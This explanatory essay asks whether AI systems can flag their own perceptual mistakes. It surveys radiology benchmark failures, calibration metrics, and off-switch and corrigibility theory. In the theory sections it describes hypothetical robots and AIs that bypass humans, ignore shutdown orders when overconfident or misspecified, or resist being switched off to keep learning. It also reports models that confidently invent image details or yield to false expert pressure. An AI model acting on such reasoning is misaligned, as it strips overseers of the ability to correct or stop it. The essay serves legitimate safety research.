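# Can AI systems reliably flag their own perceptual errors for correction?

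## What it means for a system to flag its own perceptual error

Self-flagging is an AI system's signal that an output may be wrong and that someone should check it. Some proposals for keeping AI systems correctable depend on this signal. The system estimates how likely it is to be mistaken, asks a person when that estimate is high, and accepts the answer. A perceptual error is a mistake about what is in the input or the surroundings, such as a tumour reported in a healthy scan, a pedestrian missed at a crossing or the wrong cup in a robot's gripper. These errors are hard to flag reliably because a system that has misread its input usually has only that input to check against.

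*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, misread an intravenous urogram, an X-ray of the urinary tract taken after an injection of dye. The patient had a ureterocele, in which the lower end of the ureter (the tube that drains the kidney) balloons into the bladder. Radiologists could see it clearly, but GPT-5 missed it. The model instead reported multiple cysts in both kidneys, which looked normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition.

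### From misreading to correction

Correcting that diagnosis through a flag takes several steps, any of which can fail. The model perceives the image, estimates its chance of error, and either raises a flag or does not. A person then checks, and the model accepts or rejects the correction.

The reading of the urogram contains two perceptual errors, a missed finding and an invented one. Datta and colleagues add mislocalisation, as when GPT-5 recognised a cyst in the chest but did not place it in the right atrium of the heart. Models can also describe images they never received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models with questions about images that were not supplied. On average, the models described visual details in more than 60 percent of cases, with no sign of doubt. A model can therefore give a diagnosis even when the scan has failed to upload.

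The system must next estimate its error, and that estimate may be far too low. Even a good estimate is useless if the system can't turn it into a flag. Models couldn't do so in the urogram test because the instructions told them to output a diagnosis on a single line and leave out any statement of uncertainty. The follow-up test, RadLE 2.0, fixed this. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it asks for a confidence rating from 0 to 4 and allows "I don't know", which scores zero, while a confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right one gains.

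Researchers use the term "deferral" for when a system hands a case to a person instead of acting on its own answer. How much deferral helps depends on how accurate that person is. On the 50 deliberately difficult cases in the first RadLE test, board-certified radiologists scored 83 percent and trainees 45 percent, so a trainee who receives a flagged case may well get it wrong too. Relying on the system can also weaken the checker's skill. The Decoder cites a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

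How much a checker adds also depends on whether people and models fail on the same inputs. In a small comparison from *MaRiO* (2026), a test that requires combining the viewpoints of several agents in a scene, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 29 of 81 questions, and every human evaluator answered 19 of those 29 correctly. This favors deferring to people, but the errors overlap somewhat. The model failed about a third of the questions that every evaluator answered correctly and nearly half of those that at least one evaluator got wrong.

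At the last step, the system can reject a valid correction or accept a false one. The test prompts in *EchoBench* (2025) include a self-described radiologist with more than 15 years of experience who insists on the wrong answer. A model that defers to every such message will adopt new errors as easily as it fixes old ones. The formal argument for accepting correction does not solve this problem, because it assumes the person knows something the system does not.

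### Perception, reasoning and goals

In another of the radiology cases, GPT-5 correctly noted that a patient's collarbone was raised, which pointed to a dislocation where the collarbone meets the shoulder blade, but it then diagnosed a posterior dislocation of the shoulder. This was an error of reasoning, because GPT-5 drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reading of the image. An error of goals would occur if a triage program read the scan and drew the right conclusion, but put the patient at the back of the queue because its developers had rewarded it for short consultations.

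A reviewer can often find a faulty inference by reading the model's explanation. But when the model has misread the image, its explanation may still be coherent, so the reviewer has to go back to the image. For example, a model that mistakenly sees cysts in both kidneys could reasonably conclude that they suggest polycystic disease.

In practice, perceptual errors can be hard to distinguish from other errors. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, which announces a test of everyday questions, gives the example of listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A wrong answer could come from misreading a colour or miscounting the letters, and the answer alone does not show which.

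Studies disagree about how many errors come from perception and how many from reasoning. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, sorted 8,573 failures by 25 models on questions about everyday images and videos. They attributed 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to inferences about things not directly visible, such as motives or hidden objects, and only 5 percent to logical deduction. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists reviewed 100 wrong answers about brain images and attributed 51 percent to reasoning, 27 percent to misread features and 13 percent to invented features. The last two categories are perceptual and total 40 percent. The studies used different tasks and definitions, but perceptual errors are a large share of the total in both.

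### Why a system is badly placed to catch its own misreading

A psychological model in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) shows the core difficulty. An observer must judge whether something is moving left (−1) or right (+1). The observer receives one noisy reading X, centred on the true value with variance σ², and answers "right" whenever X is above zero. In what Fleming and Daw call a first-order system, the same X also determines confidence, which is the probability the system assigns to its answer being correct. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule makes that confidence 1/(1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²)), which never falls below one half.

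Suppose σ is 1 and the true direction is left. A reading of +0.05 produces the wrong answer with 52 percent confidence, and a sensible rule would flag it. A reading of +1.5 is less common but produces the same wrong answer with 95 percent confidence. Because the system has no information besides X, it cannot distinguish that reading from the same reading when the true direction is right.

So a first-order system can report low confidence, but when it chooses between two options, it can never rate its choice as more likely wrong than right. With more options, its confidence can drop below one half, but the chosen answer still ranks first. To detect an error, the system needs a second reading that is at least partly independent of the first. Fleming and Daw's second-order model includes one, and in their simulations the ability to detect errors disappears as the two readings become identical.

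Language models do have something like a second reading. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. The model confirmed 98 percent of its right answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. A first-order system could not have rejected the remaining wrong answers. But these were factual questions, where the model could fail to recall an answer and still recognise a bad one. When a model rechecks its answer about an image, it normally uses the same encoding of the image as it did the first time.

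That encoding may already have lost the information needed to flag an error. A vision network turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, which keeps what proved useful in training and discards much of the rest. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that if an unfamiliar image gets the same representation as a familiar one, the system gives it the same high confidence. Researchers call this feature collapse, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that it makes it impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from the high-level representation. Accuracy tests do not reveal the problem, as *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows with two small networks that both score about 99 percent. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) argues more generally that no representation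 can capture every way two examples might differ, so any estimate of uncertainty rests on strong assumptions.

Some misreadings, though, occur even when the model has the relevant information. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, and concentrates on 83 samples where altering the image hardly affected the answer. A simple classifier attached to each model's vision component could still tell altered images from originals 72 to 79 percent of the time, so the models had encoded the change but not used it. Detecting that a picture has changed is much less than knowing what it shows, but *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) provides further evidence. On a third of the questions about art style in one benchmark, the relevant visual information was present inside the language model but did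 not reach the output. Errors like these leave information inside the model that a better readout might detect.

### Measuring whether the flags are any good

Suppose two systems each read 1,000 images and get 900 right. System A reports 90 percent confidence on every image. System B reports 98 percent confidence on 800 images and gets 784 of them right. It reports 58 percent confidence on the other 200 and gets 116 right.

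| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Errors in the 200 images a person checks | about 20, choosing at random | 84, choosing the least confident |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Of the outputs given 80 percent confidence, for example, 80 percent should be right. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group outputs by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. System A has one group with a gap of zero, so its ECE is zero. System B has two groups, and its ECE is 0.8 × |0.98 − 0.98| + 0.2 × |0.58 − 0.58|, which is also zero.

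The two systems differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones. It is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes AUROC as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong output in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. With 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, there are 90,000 pairs. For System A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. For System B the right output has the higher confidence in 784 × 84 = 65,856 pairs and ties in 22,288, so its AUROC is (65,856 + 11,144) / 90,000, or about 0.86.

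If System B defers on its 200 doubtful images, it handles the other 80 percent itself, a share called its coverage. A perfect checker would fix 84 of the 100 errors. The other 16 are silent errors, which the system made with high confidence and so did not flag for the checker.

Real systems can drift toward System A. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ECE of zero can coexist with an AUROC of 0.5, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) finds that common recalibration methods move systems in that direction. These methods lower confidence on all questions until it is near the average accuracy, which improves ECE but leaves discrimination poor. The reverse also happens. In an example from *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025), a system ranks its answers perfectly but never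 reports confidence above 0.1 percent. A person could still review its answers from least to most confident, but a fixed rule such as "flag anything under 80 percent" would flag them all.

Real systems can fall far short of System B. In *Confident but Unreliable*, Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026) asked six small open models multiple-choice questions about some 4,000 brain MRI slices and had them state a confidence with each answer. ECE ranged from 0.27 to 0.40. The most accurate model, Google's Gemma-4-12B, got 33 percent of its answers wrong, and 33 percent of its answers were both wrong and at least 80 percent confident. Flagging only answers below 80 percent confidence would therefore have missed practically all of its errors. The same rule would have missed nearly three quarters of the errors made by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the lowest share among the six. These models are much smaller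 than the leading ones, so the results are weak evidence of how the leading models perform.

People are not especially good at flagging their own perceptual errors. The human participants in the study by Guo and colleagues also recorded whether they were sure of their answers. They were unsure on 63 of 522 tasks, and their scores imply 9 errors among those 63 and 27 among the rest. Checking only the doubtful answers would therefore have caught a quarter of their mistakes. The missed errors mattered less because people were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the best model.

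A system can also avoid silent errors by rarely being confident. *RadRef* (2026) compares models that estimate the probability of a finding in a medical image, and counts an estimate as confident if it is at least 75 or at most 25 percent. RadVLM-7B never confidently ruled out a finding that was there, but it was confident about only 6.5 percent of findings, so a hospital that sent the uncertain ones to a radiologist would send nearly all of them.

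### Noisy input and missing knowledge

A system can be uncertain because the input is poor or because it hasn't learned enough. A blurred scan may fit two diagnoses equally well, and more training would not show which is right. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A sharp scan of a disease that was absent from the training data causes epistemic uncertainty, which more training could reduce. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) measures epistemic uncertainty by how improbable the image's internal representation is, given the representations the network has produced before, and aleatoric uncertainty by how widely the predicted answers vary once that representation is fixed.

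A blurred scan and a rare disease call for different responses. A person may not be able to read the blurred scan any better than the model can, so the useful response is to take another scan. A specialist may recognize the rare disease at once, but the model is less likely to flag that case, because ordinary output probabilities mainly capture uncertainty between the classes the model already knows. Feature collapse can also give the unfamiliar image nearly the same internal representation as a typical example of one of those classes.

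Models also respond unevenly to different defects in the evidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence fell when information was missing but not when the evidence conflicted. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) found in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* that neural networks' uncertainty tracked human uncertainty only weakly on three sets of images. A clinician therefore cannot assume that the system will flag a scan that looks ambiguous to her.

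### Where confidence can be read

The most direct source is the output probabilities. An image classifier assigns a probability to each label, and a language model assigns one to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Because these probabilities come from the process that chose the answer, they are the closest thing to Fleming and Daw's first-order signal. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers the model would later reject (AUROC 0.48), but the confidence it stated in words did (0.74).

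Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure agreement. This reveals when a model's answers vary, but it misses errors that the model repeats consistently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on 99 trivia questions with two models. One model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three further samples. The other made eight and repeated two. The same can happen with images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of a person who faces the viewer but looks to the left. Four current models, including GPT-6 Astra, each answered three times out of three that the person was looking at the viewer. This is a single example, picked to illustrate a failure, but it also suggests that polling different models may help less than hoped. Guo and colleagues found that on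 tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80 percent failed for the same reason.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small classifier, on its activations. A probe on the activations just after Gemma's answer had an AUROC of 0.96 for predicting which errors the model would reject, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward signals. The probe predicted the model's own verdict, not the truth, but the result means that the activations contain information missing from the model's stated confidence.

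The remaining option is stated confidence, the number or phrase a model produces when asked how sure it is. Users of a closed chatbot often have nothing else. Stated confidence did well in the small trivia study, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, and badly on the brain scans. It also depends on how the request is phrased. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the question about confidence, between 4 and 9 percent of answers crossed an 80 percent threshold, which would have somewhat changed the set of cases flagged for a person to check. A single number also mixes doubt about the image with doubt about the reasoning. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to state the two separately, although *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) finds that the visual score often stays much the same when the description it is meant to rate changes.

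## The formal case that an uncertain agent accepts correction

A flag helps only if the system then waits for an answer and acts on it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known argument that a system could have its own reason to do so. A machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once switched off. They proposed leaving the machine uncertain about what the person wants and having it treat her decisions as evidence. Their result depends on the machine's uncertainty, which a silent error removes.

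### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

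Both players receive the same payoff. This rules out, for example, a system whose developers rewarded it for being relied on.

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)·U], averaged over the robot's beliefs. Without waiting, the robot's best option is to act if E[U] is positive and to switch itself off if it is negative. The incentive to wait is the difference:

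Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U is not negative. Δ is then never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Waiting gains E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0) over acting, because it avoids the bad outcomes, and E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0) over switching off, because it keeps the good ones. Δ is the smaller of these gains, and neither can be negative. The result is related to the theorem that free information never lowers expected value, since the human's decision reveals whether U is negative.

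Suppose a kitchen robot is about to pour a bottle into a pan. Pouring is worth +10 if the bottle holds cooking oil and −50 if it holds cleaning fluid, and the robot puts the probability of oil at 0.9. Pouring immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because she stops every bad pour. The robot therefore gains 5 in expectation by waiting.

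Even if the human wrongly blocks 2 percent of good pours, waiting is worth 0.98 × 9 = 8.82, more than twice the value of acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse mistakes with a more general model. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). When β is close to zero she is almost always right, and when it is very large she decides nearly at random. Her mistakes are most common when little is at stake. Theorem 2 then gives

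Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of the human's permission curve, which measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her decision, which shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes certain. The second is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. A robot that is certain about U has no reason to wait unless the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

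Programming the robot to be very unsure of everything would strengthen its incentive to defer, but it would also make the robot less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot is most valuable to the human when its uncertainty is calibrated to the evidence. The loss from extra doubt is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### A robot that misreads the bottle

Suppose the robot now misreads the label and puts the probability of oil at 0.999. The human still wrongly blocks 2 percent of good pours.

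| Robot's probability of oil | Act at once | Wait for a faultless human | Wait for a human who blocks 2% of good pours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 8.82 |
| 0.999 | 9.94 | 9.99 | 9.79 |

Acting now looks better than waiting for the fallible human by 0.15, so the robot pours without asking. If such readings are right only 90 percent of the time, the human gets 4 on average instead of the 8.82 she could have had. The robot's goal and arithmetic are correct, and its only error is the probability it started from.

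Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, make it easy to see why the decision flips. They objected that normal distributions and smooth error curves are seldom realistic, and replaced them with any belief and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on just five quantities: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting when the harm she would prevent exceeds the benefit she would wrongly block:

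P(bad) × P(she blocks it) × harm > P(good) × P(she blocks it) × benefit

When the probability of oil is 0.9, the left side is 0.1 × 1 × 50 = 5 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.18. At 0.999 they are 0.05 and 0.20. The two sides are equal at about 0.996, so the robot stops consulting this human once it estimates its chance of error at less than 0.4 percent. All five quantities are the robot's beliefs. Generalising the theorem removes the doubtful assumptions about the shape of these beliefs but does not make them accurate.

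A robot this confident might also ignore an order it did hear. Suppose it waits, the human says stop, and it is free to disobey. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cleaning fluid rises from 0.1 percent to 4.8 percent. The robot still values pouring at about 7, because it attributes the order to one of her occasional mistakes. If the initial probability had been 10 percent, the same order would have raised it to 85 percent, and the robot would have valued pouring at about −41.

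The theorem was meant for a robot that is unsure what the human wants. In the kitchen example, the robot knows she wants no cleaning fluid in her food, but it is unsure what the bottle contains. The algebra is the same because U can be uncertain for either reason. However, while the human knows her own preferences better than the robot does more or less by definition, she doesn't necessarily know more about what a bottle contains or a scan shows. She may have filled the bottle herself, or she may be in another room and unable to see it.

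Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in a footnote that even a robot that knew exactly what the human wanted could still need an off switch, because the human may have a key fact that the robot lacks and so see that its plan is disastrous. This is a good reason to keep the switch, but the robot is not guaranteed to leave it alone unless it also allows for the possibility that the human might know something it doesn't.

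### When each side sees only part of the situation

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, analyzed a version of the game in which the human no longer knows everything that matters. The robot and the human each receive a private observation, and possibly neither knows the full state of the world. They still share the payoff, and the human is still rational, but the best joint plan sometimes has the robot bypass her.

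Their main example concerns a program that deletes files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and her assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

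If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 she expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, and on version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The expected payoff of this plan is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern, the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, more than any other plan achieves. However, the assistant then runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the human would have stopped if she had known the code type.

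If the human's observation contains everything relevant in the assistant's, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always defers to the human. If the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant never defers.

That second result fits perceptual errors badly. It implies that a radiologist who looks at the same X-ray as a model has nothing to add, yet radiologists saw the ureterocele that GPT-5 missed. The proposition assumes that both players extract everything their observations contain, so it excludes misreadings, which a second reader can catch even with no new data.

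Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this by modifying the file example so that there are three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two code types, A and B. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits, and the plan is worth 1. When she sees the whole number, the best plan is worth 4/3, and the assistant runs type A code without asking. It waits only for type B, so when it waits, she knows the code is type B and can now use that knowledge to separate version 1.0 from 1.1. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

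The same complication affects messages. If the assistant can transmit its whole observation, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. If it has only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring. A "check this" flag is a very limited message, so the theory does not guarantee that a slightly more detailed one will increase deference.

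These results show that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. They also assume that feedback carries no penalty and that there is only a single round. Still, their examples refute the general claim that a cooperative robot will always defer to a rational human.

### Models that leave out the truth

A blurred label is easy to fit into these games because the robot receives a noisy observation and holds a belief that allows for the noise. A silent error is harder to include because the robot's assumptions about its own noise are wrong. Researchers call this misspecification, meaning that the learner's model leaves out the true possibility, so no amount of evidence can lead the learner to it.

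*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a game in which a human repeatedly orders a robot to take an action and the robot decides whether to comply. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights, and the robot infers them from her orders. If the robot's model is right and the human sometimes errs, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the weights does better on average than one that obeys every order, but only because it sometimes disobeys.

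A wrong model can reverse the result. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of those features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still outperformed blind obedience. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

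They also proposed a way for a robot to detect that it lacks a feature. Suppose it rates three actions on two features, with scores of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action strictly best. If the human orders it, she is either making a mistake or responding to something the robot does not represent. The test begins with a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, the robot finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. A robot with the right features should almost always pass. One that fails too often concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than a robot without the test when features were missing and equally well when none were.

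This addresses part of the problem. A robot that can't tell hot pans from cold ones might notice that its owner's orders make no sense given the features it can detect, and assume she may have a good reason for them. But robots can also discount corrections they can't explain.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed how a different mistake defeats both the off-switch theorem and the test. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) games, now usually called assistance games, include the off-switch game. In Carey's main example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so she gets either +2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1 and shutdown is worth 0. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus. Such a robot expects the risky action to yield 2 or 54, both of which beat the alternatives,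 so nothing it learns about θ will make it obey an order to stop.

The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no case yields more than 2, the human can expect a loss whatever she does. The earlier theorems do not apply because they assume the robot's beliefs are correct given its evidence, but this robot is certain of a false formula.

Carey's reply to Milli and colleagues bears more directly on perception. Milli's test works by finding orders that the robot cannot explain. Suppose the human always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot cannot tell them apart and records both as the same action. It predicts her choices perfectly, so the test finds no unexplained orders and the robot passes. When the trial period ends, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently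 ignore shutdown orders. This failure resembles feature collapse in a vision network.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers disagree about whether ignoring some shutdown orders is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. Much of the disagreement depends on how far to trust the robot's model. If the model is right, the robot helps a mistaken human by overruling her. But people usually want an off switch for when something has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the robot's model.

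### Repeated decisions, costly answers and the end of learning

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, relaxed three other assumptions of the off-switch result one at a time and found that each change could break the result. They suggested partial repairs for repeated rounds and for human error, but none for costly answers.

The original game lasts one round. If there are 100 rounds and the human responds to the first proposal by ordering a shutdown, the robot learns that this proposal was bad, but it may still prefer to stay on and propose something else in round two. If the human can also answer "wait", she can reject a proposal without ending the game, so an order to shut down means that no other action is worth trying.

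Human error also matters more over many rounds, because a long plan is harder to judge than a single action, so the robot has more reason to discount the human's verdict. It could ask only about small steps, but it would then have to ask many more questions, which take up the human's time and attention. A robot that asks permission to pick up each mug is safe but nearly useless. Once the burden of asking is taken into account, the robot's best policy is sometimes to act without consulting anyone.

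The penalty for interrupting a human makes silent errors worse for the kitchen robot. Even if the human never makes mistakes, waiting seems to gain only 0.05 when the robot is 99.9 percent sure, compared with 5 when it is 90 percent sure. A penalty of 0.1 would stop the robot from asking in the first case but not in the second.

Freedman and Gleave found some comfort in how their agents failed. The agents mostly paused, sought more information or chose something cautious, and seldom carried out the plan the human had rejected. A commenter on the post argued that the deeper danger is a robot with the wrong model of the human, rather than human error itself, because a robot can still defer to an irrational human if it knows exactly how she is irrational. Freedman and Gleave agreed that such misspecification is a severe problem.

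Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a more basic objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out the objection and replies from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. An AI with a badly wrong model of human wishes might be convinced that people want the universe filled with paperclips and be unsure only of the colour. It starts making blue ones, and people try to switch it off. The order is evidence that blue is wrong, but by its own model the AI does better to resist, find out which colour people prefer, and make paperclips in that colour. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people only until it has learned all it can.

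Russell replied that this AI is certain of something false, which can't happen with a sensible prior. If its prior gives some probability to every serious possibility, evidence can correct the AI's beliefs. Staying on to gather information is also an action that people might object to, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the original argument for asking first still applies. An AI whose final model was only 0.1 percent off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves unaided.

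Yudkowsky answered that the AI would stop deferring once it expected no further evidence worth the effort of collecting, even if it was still uncertain. It could foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle far from true human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky's argument works if the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, and Russell's works otherwise.

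An agent might finish learning what people want, but each new bottle or scan presents facts it has not yet observed, which renews its uncertainty and its reason to ask. It can still run out of useful evidence about a single image. If a model rereads a scan with the same visual encoding and gets the same answer, it may have nothing more to learn on its own, even if the answer is wrong. Whether it then accepts a radiologist's correction depends on how much weight it gives her judgment.

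Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that an agent certain of its objective can still value supervision if it expects people to catch its mistakes. It could even be certain that it errs at some fixed rate. For example, the kitchen robot might be 99.9 percent sure of every label it reads but keep a record showing that one such reading in ten was wrong. If it relied on the record, it would again assign a probability of 0.9 to its reading being correct, and it would wait. This would work as long as the new bottles resembled those in the record.

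### Accepting correction at any level of confidence

The alternative is to make the robot respond to corrections in the same way however confident it is. The kitchen example supports this strongly. If the robot's 99.9 percent confidence is justified, obeying the fallible human lowers the average payoff by 0.15. If the true figure is 90 percent, obeying her raises it by 4.82. A designer who saw more than about a 3 percent chance of the second case would do better with the obedient robot.

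Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced "corrigibility" as a research goal in a 2015 paper and proposed criteria for it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates these criteria, none of which mentions the agent's uncertainty: an agent should shut down when asked, should not prevent people from asking, should not seek its own shutdown, should build only successors that also obey, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

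One early method for meeting them is utility indifference. The designer gives the agent a compensating reward when someone shuts it down, equal to what it expected from continuing. A robot that expects 9.94 from pouring receives 9.94 for stopping, so it has nothing to gain by resisting, whether or not it has read the label correctly. Carey showed that a simple version is fragile, because the robot will choose a route on which the switch never comes into play if that route offers even slightly more reward. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that an indifferent agent has no incentive to keep the shutdown equipment working or ensure the human is well informed.

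Carey and Everitt's own approach is to define good behaviour directly. They prove that an agent benefits the human on average, compared with a neutral level of zero, if three conditions hold:

- Obedience: the agent always shuts down when she asks.
- Vigilance: she asks whenever, given what she knows, continuing is worse in expectation than stopping.
- Caution: stopping is never harmful on average.

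The proof does not use the agent's confidence. It splits the possible situations in two. Where continuing looks worse than stopping given her information, she asks the agent to stop, and it does. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The total value is therefore at least that of always stopping, which is at least zero by the caution condition.

However, the outcome also depends heavily on what she knows. Suppose she cannot see the bottle but knows that the robot misreads one label in ten. Pouring is worth 4 on average and stopping is worth 0, so she can be fully vigilant and still let it pour. One pan in ten then gets cleaning fluid. If she can see the bottle, she can stop the bad pours, and the same robot is worth 9 on average. The guarantee holds in both cases, but obedience only helps with the errors she notices. If the robot doesn't flag its errors, she has to notice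 them herself, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the constant supervision their definition requires may be impractical.

Nayebi goes further and makes the agent ask every time. The agent maximises five scores, weighted so that deference to the human always outweighs its task. In the one-step version, it earns +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, and the task's value is capped too low to outweigh that difference. The best policy is therefore to wait after every observation, even where Garber's agent would have acted. Such an agent does not need to know when it is wrong, but it hands every decision to a person, so its coverage is zero and it does no selective flagging.

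Some of the other scores still depend on perception. One rewards the agent only if everything it tells the human is true of both the world and its own observation. An agent that has misread a label can meet this standard by reporting only what its sensor registered, or by saying nothing. If it tells her that the bottle contains oil, the statement is false even if the agent believes it. Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the scores are learned and so imperfect. In the one-step case, the bound requires the error in the learned total to stay small in every situation. Vision systems often violate that kind of condition because they can be accurate on average but far off on an unusual image. Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty lies in data coverage and generalisation.

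*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game and argues that a safe agent needs both uncertainty about human preferences and incomplete preferences of its own, meaning that it does not rank every pair of outcomes.

### From theorems to built systems

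Positive results such as Theorem 1 show that an agent defers to the human if it chooses the best action given accurate beliefs and if the human and the game meet certain conditions. These results apply to a real system only as far as it meets those conditions. Negative results are easier to apply, because one counterexample is enough to show that uncertainty and good intentions do not guarantee deference in general.

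It is debatable whether current systems resemble these agents at all. Astral Codex Ten discusses the objection that nobody knows how to train a neural network to be uncertain about human wishes in the required sense. Russell replied that this applies to systems built purely by deep learning, and that future systems may combine learned components with explicitly programmed ones. A vision-language model assigns probabilities to its outputs, but it does not necessarily compare the value of acting with the value of asking.

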